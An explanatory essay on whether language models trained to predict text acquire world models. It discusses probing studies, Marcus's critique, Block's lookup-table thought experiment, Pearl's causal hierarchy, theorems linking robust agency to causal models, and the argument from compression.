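# Can a statistically trained representation do the work of a semantic model of the world?

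## The dispute and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers disagree about what happens inside such a program when it answers questions about geography, family relations or chess. Some think it could not predict text so well without an internal model of the things the text describes. Others think it has gathered a huge stock of correlations between words, and that no quantity of correlations amounts to a model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost 50-50 over whether a program trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

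Both views appeared in an exchange in October 2023. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places and dated events through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and could read approximate locations and dates off its internal activity. They took this as evidence that Llama-2 had learned a compact model of whatever process produced the data. They concluded that training on text prediction alone is enough for "learning a literal map of the world" if the language model and its data are large enough. Their critics quoted a version of the abstract that contained the phrase "literal world models"; another version has the milder "basic ingredients of a world model".

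In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, writing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He pointed out that far simpler methods can pick up geographic patterns in text. Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee appear in sentences about the Great Lakes. Researchers had already recovered rough geography from such patterns in 2009 and 2017.

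The two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggested. Gurnee and Tegmark granted that static representations of space and time are only an ingredient of a "dynamic causal world model". Much of the dispute was over how much a system must be able to do before it counts as a "model".

### What Marcus and Davis ask of a model

Marcus's essay does not formally define a model, but its complaints imply a fairly definite requirement. A system must be able to use the model for other tasks, as when a robot navigates by it or a graphics program draws from it. He writes that models that cannot serve such purposes are "scarcely worthy of the name".

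Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Marcus, turned this into a test. The map that Gurnee and Tegmark published places a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. The test is to ask the language model how far one of those cities is from a city that the map places correctly. If the model calculates distances from its internal map, its answer should reflect the map's error. If the answer is correct, or wrong in an unrelated way, it came from somewhere else. Davis said he would bet very long odds that the model does not use the map's positions.

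The test is clever because it looks for matching errors, which are much less likely to occur by luck than matching right answers. Its weakness is that the published map comes from a second, much smaller program, which the researchers trained to translate the network's internal activity into latitude and longitude. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld a whole country from that program's training, it put the country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position, and they suspected that it had memorised the conversion from the network's coordinates to human ones. If the map puts a city in the Atlantic, the error may therefore come from the second program, in which case the network would not repeat it when asked for a distance.

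A cleaner test is to change the internal state itself and see whether the answers change. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did something close to this two months later in *More than Correlation*. They edited the internal states of two small language models so that the position decoded from a city's name moved nearer to the true one or further from it, and accuracy at naming the city's country rose or fell to match. The edited states therefore do affect answers, at least on a coarser matter than distance. But "causal" has two senses here, and a state can be causal in one without being causal in the other. The editing experiment tested whether changing a state changes the output. When Marcus asks for a causal model, he presumably means one that represents what causes what in the world, so that it can be used to work out what would happen if something were different.

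Marcus also wants a model that one can query. In his chess example, someone stops a game after 37 moves and asks how many white bishops are left, or what happened to a pawn captured a few moves earlier. A program that records the board and the moves can immediately answer these and any other questions about the game, including ones its designers did not foresee. Marcus conjectured that ChatGPT, as it stood in 2023, could not do this reliably.

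The last demand is reliable inference on new questions. A system may encode Newark's approximate longitude and still fail to work out whether Newark lies off the coast of the United States. Davis added that the decoded map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, so two neighbouring islands at 179 and −179 degrees come out 358 degrees apart. Again, the fault may lie in how the map was decoded. Gurnee and Tegmark had fitted longitude as a plain number, and Chen and colleagues got a more recognisable world map by fitting distances over the surface of a globe.

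Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made the point about reliability by joking that, on this reasoning, Google Search has a model of physics. The number of pages a search returns does correlate somewhat with physical reality, because people write about the world. Marcus comments that the counts will be right on some matters and wrong on others, and that nobody would let them guide a domestic robot. The joke works because everyone knows roughly how a search engine counts pages. The two sides dispute whether a trained network does anything comparable, so the joke illustrates Marcus's position more than it supports it.

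In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities within some slice of the world. A database of people and their addresses counts, as does a physics engine or a chess program's record of the board. He also complains that one cannot point to the place in a language model that holds everything the system has on a given person. This is a demand about how a system is built, unlike the demands of 2023, which were about performance. A network might in principle meet all the 2023 demands with its information scattered over millions of numbers.

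Other researchers use different criteria for a world model. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) admits that the field has no consensus on what a world model is. The team defines it as a compression of how physical states change into one another, built with finite computing power. Marcus doubts that a rule for deriving the next state from the present one is enough.

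Mitchell reports a more practical ranking from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who orders models by the questions one can answer with them. For the solar system, a look-up table gives only stored answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can calculate how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Gurnee and Tegmark had claimed to find a map. Marcus wanted a semantic model, which is higher on this scale because its parts stand for things and relations in a domain and one can query it for new inferences.

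### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them without anyone writing them by hand.

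A language model is trained to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word; OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "To be or not to", a trained network gives "be" a high probability. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the network gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions of examples.

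As the network processes a text, it computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. In the Llama-2 models, each list has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. The list is a vector, which you can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. These vectors are the network's internal activity. A trained representation is a pattern in this activity that the network acquired because adjusting its weights reduced prediction error.

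People can't interpret thousands of raw numbers by looking at them, so researchers use probes. A probe is a simple classifier or regression, trained separately from the network, that takes the vector and returns a feature. The probe behind Gurnee and Tegmark's map multiplied the vector for a place name by a fitted table of numbers to get a latitude and a longitude, and they tested it on names not used in the fitting. A probe that succeeds on new cases shows that the vector contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark warned. They also found that their models had trouble with basic questions about spatial relations unless the models reasoned in several steps.

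In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from the internet. The resulting model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it by adjusting its weights further, using selected examples of conversation and human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Gurnee and Tegmark studied models that had only been pretrained.

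A model can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Mitchell recalls a network that learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Its makers found that it tended to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training data. Sceptics worry that language models similarly give right answers for reasons that will fail on the next unusual case.

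### "It only predicts tokens"

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that a system cannot have some capacity merely because its workings can be described in lower-level, less flattering terms. A popular argument about language models commits this fallacy. It holds that because engineers train these systems to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all they do, and so they cannot have a model of the world. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

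To make the argument valid, a critic would have to add the premise that no system built from such operations could have the capacity in question, and would need evidence for that premise. Complexity theory offers arguments of this type, with provable bounds on what the transformer, the standard design for language models, can compute under various constraints. But these bounds apply to certain classes of computation and are far from a proof that a network cannot hold a map.

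The philosophers Millière and Buckner restate the point in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), where they find two mistakes in the short argument. It leaves out fine-tuning, which optimises the network for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities. A network could lower it by memorising passages, exploiting shallow cues like the ruler, or keeping track of the situation the text describes, and the training objective would be the same in each case. To find out which of these happened, researchers have to examine the trained network.

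None of this is evidence that a network has a world model. Millière and Buckner propose assuming that a language model is a "Blockhead" until the evidence shows otherwise. The name comes from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds intelligent-seeming conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic prepared list.

Most of Marcus's case avoids the fallacy because it rests on errors that trained systems have made, such as illegal chess moves and false biographical details. This is the right sort of evidence, and results from newer systems can overturn his conclusion. His slogan about correlations, however, can sound as if he had decided the question in advance.

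### Performance and meaning

The word "semantic" in Marcus's slogan covers two questions. The first is functional and asks whether the trained system does what a semantic model does, such as answering new questions about its domain and drawing reliable conclusions. The second is whether the system's internal states mean anything. For example, if a pattern of activity varies with the location of whatever city the text mentions, the pattern might be about the city, or only about the words that people tend to write near the city's name.

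Marcus's own examples show that these questions are separate. A database of addresses easily meets his functional requirements, yet few people would say that the entries mean anything to the database. They mean something to the clerks who fill it in and consult it. If a world model needs nothing more than that, then Marcus is asking for a certain kind of performance, and a theory of meaning is irrelevant.

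The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses a thought experiment to isolate the question of meaning. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears of it. A language model whose weights have not been updated still answers "Warsaw". This is an error if the model's task is to state the capital, but not if its task is to produce the most likely next token, since most people are still writing "Warsaw". The output and the internal processing are the same under both descriptions, and only the standard of success differs. According to Williams, we have to settle that standard before we can say whether the model's internal states represent Poland or only Polish place names in English prose.

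The functional question comes first because experiments can make progress on it while philosophers still disagree about meaning. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, for example, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) told language models that one person was the mother of a second, who was the mother of a third, and then asked how the first and third were related. Models with more than about ten billion weights inferred the unstated relationship even when the names were random strings of three letters. When the researchers altered the models' internal states, the answers changed in predictable ways. The models had mostly stored the relationships as separate links, rather than in a single overall map, and combined them when a question required it. Such a result is evidence about what the system can do, whatever its states turn out to mean. It also sharpens the question of meaning, because a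 critic who accepts that the system can do these things must then explain what it still lacks.

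## What functional equivalence would require

Two systems are functionally equivalent if they do the same things over a stated range of questions, interventions and tasks. For example, a multiplication table that stops at twelve is equivalent to a calculator for multiplying whole numbers up to twelve, but not for larger numbers. The claim that a trained network is as good as a semantic model therefore means little until someone states the range, and people on the two sides of the dispute have had different ranges in mind.

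### Grades of equivalence

A barometer's needle falls when air pressure falls, and low pressure also tends to bring rain. Suppose one system explicitly models air pressure as driving both the needle and the weather, and another is a network that has learned from years of barometer readings and rainfall records. The network could match the model in any of six respects, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

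| What has to match | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Predictions on familiar data | The needle fell this morning, as it often has before. Will it rain? |
| Predictions on all inputs | The needle is lower than in any past record. Will it rain? |
| Answers about interventions | Someone pushes the needle down by hand. Will it rain? |
| Answers about counterfactuals | The needle fell yesterday and it rained. Would it have rained if the needle had been stuck? |
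| Transfer to new tasks | Given a few readings from a mountain path, can the system learn to tell height from pressure? |
| Internal causal organisation | Does the system contain a state for air pressure, and does changing that state change its predictions for both the needle and the rain? |

A network that has learned only that a low barometer reading goes with rain can forecast well from any reading, familiar or not, and still wrongly predict rain when someone pushes the needle down. Transfer is a separate matter because it depends on how a system learns. Two systems that now give the same answer to every question may generalise differently from the same new data if they have different inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some generalisations over others that also fit the data. One test of transfer, the inductive bias probe, compares how networks generalise from the same new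 data.

The grades are not strictly ordered. If a system takes questions in plain English, "What happens if someone pushes the needle?" is itself an input, so a match on all inputs would include interventions and counterfactuals. Here, "all inputs" therefore means all observations of the kind the system learned to predict. A system could also have the right internal organisation and still answer badly because its arithmetic is poor.

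*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes a "predictor", which predicts one step correctly, from a "simulator", which chains steps into long sequences that depend on the actions taken and obey the laws of the domain. The top level is an "evolver", which revises its own model when its predictions fail. The survey uses "world model" for systems that can answer questions about what an intervention would change, so accurate prediction alone is not enough under its definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also requires a useful model to predict how an environment changes under intervention, as well as how observations vary together.

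No one in the dispute denies that language models predict familiar text well. To establish that a trained representation can function as a semantic model, optimists must also show that it gives correct answers about interventions and transfers to new situations. Marcus's 2023 demands fall under these same grades of equivalence. His later complaint about scattered information concerns the last grade, internal organisation, and no performance test could answer it. Some philosophers hold that even a match in organisation would leave a difference in content.

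### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block tried to refute a behavioural definition of intelligence with an imaginary machine that philosophers now call Blockhead. The definition says that a system is intelligent in conversation if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block asks us to consider every sequence of sentences that a typist could produce in an hour. The number is enormous but finite. A large and clever team picks out the sequences in which one of the two parties always makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply, and records them all on tape.

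The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine then picks a sequence that begins with A, B and C, types its fourth sentence, and continues this way until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

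During the hour, the machine passes the weak tests of equivalence and also matches an intelligent speaker on interventions, counterfactuals and even transfer. It would predict the weather from a barometer reading as well as its programmers could, and it would correctly say that pushing the needle does not bring rain, because somebody on the team worked that out. If the judge spent half an hour teaching it a new card game, it would go on to discuss the game intelligently, because the tape includes sensible continuations of that lesson.

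A system that reads its replies from a tape has no internal state for air pressure. In a semantic model, many answers depend on one quantity, so changing that quantity changes all of them. On the tape every reply is a separate entry, so altering one reply about the barometer would leave every other reply as it was, including those that now contradict it.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He admitted that he could not say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, only that his machine lacks it. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it is unintelligent. If he is right, a good enough behavioural test would detect a lookup table without anyone inspecting its inner processes.

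Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but a real network has to fit on a disk. If the judge has just ten sensible things to say at each of 100 turns, a complete tape has to cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The largest Llama-2 model has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes. It cannot hold such a table of conversations, so it has to produce many different replies with the same machinery. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is bounded and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

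Block's verdict also depended on where the replies came from. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He allowed that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had built it. Nobody wrote a language model's replies in advance, although people wrote the text it learned from.

None of this shows that a network has a world model, because a network that isn't a lookup table could still rely on thousands of shortcuts, each covering a group of similar cases. Millière and Buckner describe the more careful sceptics as thinking that language models interpolate, doing well on cases close to their training examples and failing unpredictably further away. As evidence, these sceptics point to tasks on which performance collapses after a trivial change of wording. But limited memory does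 affect what we can learn from a behavioural test. No test of an hour or less could expose Block's machine, since its tape covers them all. By contrast, if a system of known and modest size answers a wide range of questions unlike anything in its training data, that is evidence that it uses some general method.

### Two coins with the same statistics

A perfect predictor can still be wrong about interventions. In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies X. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y. Under either model, someone who only observes will see X and Y both come up 1 half the time and both come up 0 the other half. The two models therefore have the same joint distribution, meaning the probability of each combination of values.

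A network trained to predict the record, X first and then Y, does best by giving X = 1 a probability of ½ and then Y = X a probability of 1. Its average loss is then one bit per pair, all of it from X. The minimum loss and the best weights are the same under model A and model B, so further training on the record will not favour one model over the other.

If someone then sets X to 1, Y equals 1 with probability 1 in model A, because Y copies X. In model B, Y equals 1 with probability ½, because setting X doesn't affect the hidden coin. If the network treats this X like any other, it will predict Y = 1 with certainty and, in model B, be wrong half the time.

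A second pair of cases shows the difference between interventions and counterfactuals. A coin toss determines which patients in a trial get a drug. In the first case, the drug has no effect, and half the patients recover with or without it. In the second, half the patients would recover only with the drug and the other half only without it. In both cases, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so even an infinitely large trial could not distinguish them. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered without it in the first case, and would have stayed ill in the second. Knowing the drug's average effect is therefore not enough to determine its effect on her.

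### Pearl's three levels and the hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. Associational questions are about what we can infer from an observation, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom, and are usually written P(y | x). Interventional questions are about the effect of an action, such as what will happen if I take an aspirin. They are written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody sets x instead of observing it. An example of a counterfactual question is whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, explained that each level needs more detailed information than the one below. Associations come from a joint distribution over the observable variables, whereas cause and effect relationships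 come from the distributions that result when someone intervenes. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered impossible for any system that learns only associations.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the coins are a typical case. Their result, the causal hierarchy theorem, is about structural causal models. Such a model has a list of variables, a rule that sets each variable from some of the others plus background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. To intervene on a variable is to replace its rule with a fixed value. For almost every such model, the three levels are distinct, meaning that some other model agrees with it on everything at a lower level and disagrees somewhere higher up. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth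 distribution has zero probability of being one.

One therefore cannot, in general, work out the effects of interventions from observations alone, however much data or computing power one has. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto for this is "no causes in, no causes out".

The motto is easy to apply too broadly. The theorem guarantees that observations leave at least one question about interventions open, not that they leave all of them open. It also covers only inference from the lower level alone. Given a partial causal graph, a diagram of which variables may affect which, one can often calculate the effect of an intervention from passive data, and much of the work of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns when and how. In the two-coin case, knowing that X and Y have no common cause and that X comes first would be enough. The theorem also sets no limit on a learner that can experiment.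 Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from what follows, on the interventional level.

Marcus's slogan that correlations aren't causal models has a precise and correct version. A system that has only a passive record of some variables, and makes no assumptions about what causes what, can almost never infer from that record the effects of intervening on *those variables*.

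### Text that reports experiments

Language models learn from text rather than from a passive record of coins, needles and patients, and text is full of sentences such as "patients randomly assigned the drug recovered sooner". As data about words, this sentence belongs to the associational level, but it conveys interventional information about the drug because it reports the result of an experiment. The hierarchy theorem compares levels for one fixed set of variables, so it doesn't prevent a system from learning the effects of drugs from sentences about them. Text also contains explanations of mechanisms, instruction manuals and arguments over who was to blame for an accident, which together cover all three levels.

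The theorem still applies to the words themselves. "Dallas" and "Texas" appear together, and the finished text does not show whether writing the first word prompted the author to write the second or the topic prompted both. But hardly anyone in the dispute cares about that question.

Matej Zečević and colleagues objected to this defence in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They accepted that text contains causal facts, and formalised this with a "meta" causal model, whose variables encode causal facts about some other model. They conjectured that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is drawing on correlations between such facts in its training text. For example, a model trained on text stating that altitude affects temperature would repeat this when asked. In their tests, the language models of the time were weak even at repeating causal facts.

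The objection combines a claim about where the knowledge comes from with a claim about what the system can do with it. The claim about origin is surely right, but it applies to people too. Most of us know that smoking causes cancer because we read it or someone told us. The claim about use is the one that matters, and experiments can test it. An experimenter can describe an invented mechanism with made-up names, say that pulling the blick raises the dax unless the wug is open, and ask what happens after someone opens the wug. The system can't answer by reciting a fact it has read. Qin and colleagues used the same sort of design to test kinship rather than causation, with relatives named by random letters, and the larger models combined the facts correctly. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, noted that large models had by then reached state-of-the-art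 accuracy on tests of causal reasoning, while researchers still disagreed over how the models did it. High scores on published tests can't settle this by themselves, because the training text may contain the same questions or similar ones.

### What robust decisions require

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

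In this set-up, some variables influence one another, and the agent observes some of them (or none), makes one decision and receives a payoff. A change is an intervention that alters one or more variables, each in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing a variable at a value, adding a constant to it or flipping it from 0 to 1. Random mixtures of such interventions also count. The agent is told which change has occurred but cannot practise under it. Its "regret" is the best average payoff available minus the average payoff it gets.

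The proof infers the causal model from the agent's choices, and this method works on the two coins. Suppose the agent wins a pound if it bets correctly on Y. Let *p* be the probability that Y = 1 when someone fixes X at 1, so that *p* is 1 in model A and ½ in model B. An observer who doesn't know *p* sets up a mixture of two interventions. With probability *q*, the observer only fixes X at 1, and otherwise the observer also forces Y to 0. The overall chance of Y = 1 is then *qp*, so a good agent bets on 1 only if *qp* is greater than ½. As the observer raises *q* from 0 towards 1, the agent switches its bet at *q* = 1/(2*p*), which is ½ in model A. In model B the agent never has a reason to switch, because *qp* reaches ½ only when *q* = 1.

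The observer can therefore calculate *p* from the switching point, then repeat the exercise with X fixed at 0. The probability that Y = 1 drops to 0 in model A, where X causes Y, and stays at ½ in model B, where it doesn't. The observer can thus tell whether X causes Y from the bets alone, without seeing the coins. Richens and Everitt extended the method to networks of any finite size by working back from the payoff one variable at a time.

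If the agent is optimal, its choices determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. If it is good but not optimal, they determine an approximation that may omit weak causal links. The approximation's error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, the errors in the recovered model rose with the agent's regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under such changes.

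Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on them to see what works. To assess their risks well, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with interventions on all the variables in the environment, including ones it never observes. Its decision must not affect the environment, which is true of making a diagnosis but not of driving a car, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to such cases. There must be no single decision that is best whatever happens. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable affects how widely payoffs vary but never their average.

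This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. An agent's good choices under interventions are themselves interventional information, and the proof shows that they are enough to reconstruct the rest of the interventional level. The theorem still limits how an agent could come to make such choices. Richens and Everitt say that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot become robust. A network that has seen only the record of the two coins cannot be reliably right about what happens when someone sets X, though it might be right because of its inductive bias or by luck.

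### Agents with many goals

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The "depth" of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state given the current state and action. This definition is more demanding than Gurnee and Tegmark's map of places.

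The proof again relies on forced choices. In one example, a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability *P*, and the robot must turn left or right before trying the grip 100 times. It meets its goal if it turns left and succeeds at most *k* times, or turns right and succeeds more than *k* times. If *P* is 0.7, a competent robot turns right when *k* is 50 and left when *k* is 90, switching at about 70. An observer can therefore estimate *P* by varying *k* and watching which way the robot turns. The same procedure works for every action in every state.

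Suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For *P* = ½, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 100, that is about 0.075. The error shrinks as goals get deeper, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it maintains its success rate over very long sequences. Rare events are the exception, because a small absolute error can be large relative to a tiny probability.

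The requirement does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal has to be met immediately after the first action, an agent can be optimal even though one can infer nothing useful about the probabilities from its choices. Neither result covers a language model that has only been pretrained, because it gives probabilities for text and does not choose actions to reach goals. The one-step result therefore does not show that next-token prediction needs no model, even though such prediction also proceeds one step at a time.

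Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell with depth at the predicted rate.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to handle new environments. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, that change together. To plan well, the agent needs the probability of each combination of values after each action. It needs to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X only if someone may interfere with one of them. "Transfer to new tasks" therefore covers two abilities, and a system may be able to adapt to new goals but not to new environments.

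Richens and colleagues claim only that the model is *encoded* in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof applies to any agent that is competent enough, however it works inside. A robot version of Block's machine, with the right action on tape for every goal and every history, would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract a world model from it in the same way. The theorems therefore link competence to information about interventions, but do not establish how the agent is organised internally. One might also object that a goal such as "succeed more than 70 times out of 100" is close to a question about the probability, so the competence the proof assumes is not far from the knowledge it derives.

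Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, partly answers this complaint by using simpler goals. The agent only has to choose well between pairs of goals, such as *r* successes in a row or *s* failures in a row, and the error then shrinks faster with depth. He also extends the original theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully see, provided δ is below ½. As he points out, the extension to hidden environments is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true states of the world and an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The goals in the proof also have no deadline, so after its first decision the agent can move at random and still be optimal. The result might fail if delay were penalised. If the goals referred to what the agent observes,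 it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

A more serious difficulty is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that a suboptimal agent whose actions are determined by the current state and the goal cannot maintain any uniform success rate over goals of unlimited depth. Because small shortfalls compound, an agent that does one per cent worse than the best possible at a repeated step falls below half the best possible success rate after 69 repetitions. The 2025 theorem still holds, because it requires competence only up to a given depth and on a small set of goals. But it makes little sense to expect a model that is accurate everywhere. A web-shopping agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of most of a site if it is right about logging in and checking out.

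Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on the probability that a particular action leads from one particular state to another, its choices determine that probability to within an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, plus a term that depends on δ. With the same numbers as before, the bound is about 0.037 instead of 0.075. But their procedure checks the agent against the true probability, so it can certify an agent's model only where that probability is already known.

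## Why compressing observations might recover the theory behind them

The theorems about agents assume skill at reaching goals, so they do not cover a network that has only learned to predict. The main reason to expect such a network to acquire a model of its subject comes from the theory of data compression. The shortest description of a long record of observations is often the law behind them, plus whatever details the law does not determine. If training pushes a network towards short descriptions, it should also push the network towards that law.

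### Good predictions make short codes

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a text using only zeros and ones, and both have a copy of the same predictor. Before each symbol, the predictor assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a symbol with probability *p*. A symbol with probability ½ takes one bit, one with probability ⅛ takes three, and a nearly certain symbol takes almost none.

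Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Alice divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per possible symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. She keeps the piece for the symbol that actually comes first, divides it using the predictor's next set of probabilities, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of her final piece is the product of the probabilities of the symbols she encoded. She sends Bob a binary fraction inside that piece, which takes more digits if the piece is narrower. Bob runs the same predictor and retraces her steps. With exact arithmetic, the message is less than two bits longer than the sum of the −log₂ *p* terms, however long the text.

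That sum is also the training loss of a language model, measured in bits, so lowering the loss shortens the code. Delétang and colleagues compressed data with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, trained mainly on text. It reduced patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent.

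These figures hold only if Bob already has the model. The seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size. But if Alice also has to send the weights, at two bytes each, the total is about 14 times the original size.

### The shortest program

A fair comparison between predictors therefore has to count both the bits needed to state the hypothesis and the bits needed to encode the data with its help. The minimum description length principle recommends the hypothesis with the smallest total. The total is huge if we list the data without a hypothesis. It is also huge if the hypothesis contains the whole data set, because the hypothesis then takes a huge number of bits to state, even though the data need no further encoding. A law is worth stating if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it takes to write down.

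The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints them and stops. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction. His predictor averages the forecasts of every predictor that one can program, and gives a starting weight of 2^−ℓ to a program that is ℓ bits long. Let *S* be the probability that this average assigns to the data so far and *q* the probability that some particular program assigns to them. Since *S* is at least 2^−ℓ times *q*,

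−log₂ *S* ≤ −log₂ *q* + ℓ.

If the true law of some domain fits into a 1,000-bit program, the total prediction loss of Solomonoff's predictor will never be more than 1,000 bits greater than that of someone who knew the law from the start, however many observations there are. Its average disadvantage per observation therefore approaches zero. No computer can run this predictor, but this bound is the best formal reason to think that compression and knowledge of laws go together.

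### From compression to laws

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, applied the idea to the history of science. He pointed out that Newton's law of gravity fits into a short piece of code that greatly compresses records of falling apples and other objects, and that general relativity compresses them further because it accounts for deviations from Newton's predictions. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposed reserving the word "discovery" for an unusually large improvement in compression. He also expected a predictive network to form internal symbols for whatever keeps recurring in its data. Since the sun comes up every day, for example, a reusable code for daylight takes less space than storing the raw images each time.

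In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the corresponding claim about language models in two conversations. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that a network good at predicting the next token must have understood the "underlying reality" that produced the text. According to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he told Jensen Huang of NVIDIA that a network that compresses text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it, and that text is "a projection of the world".

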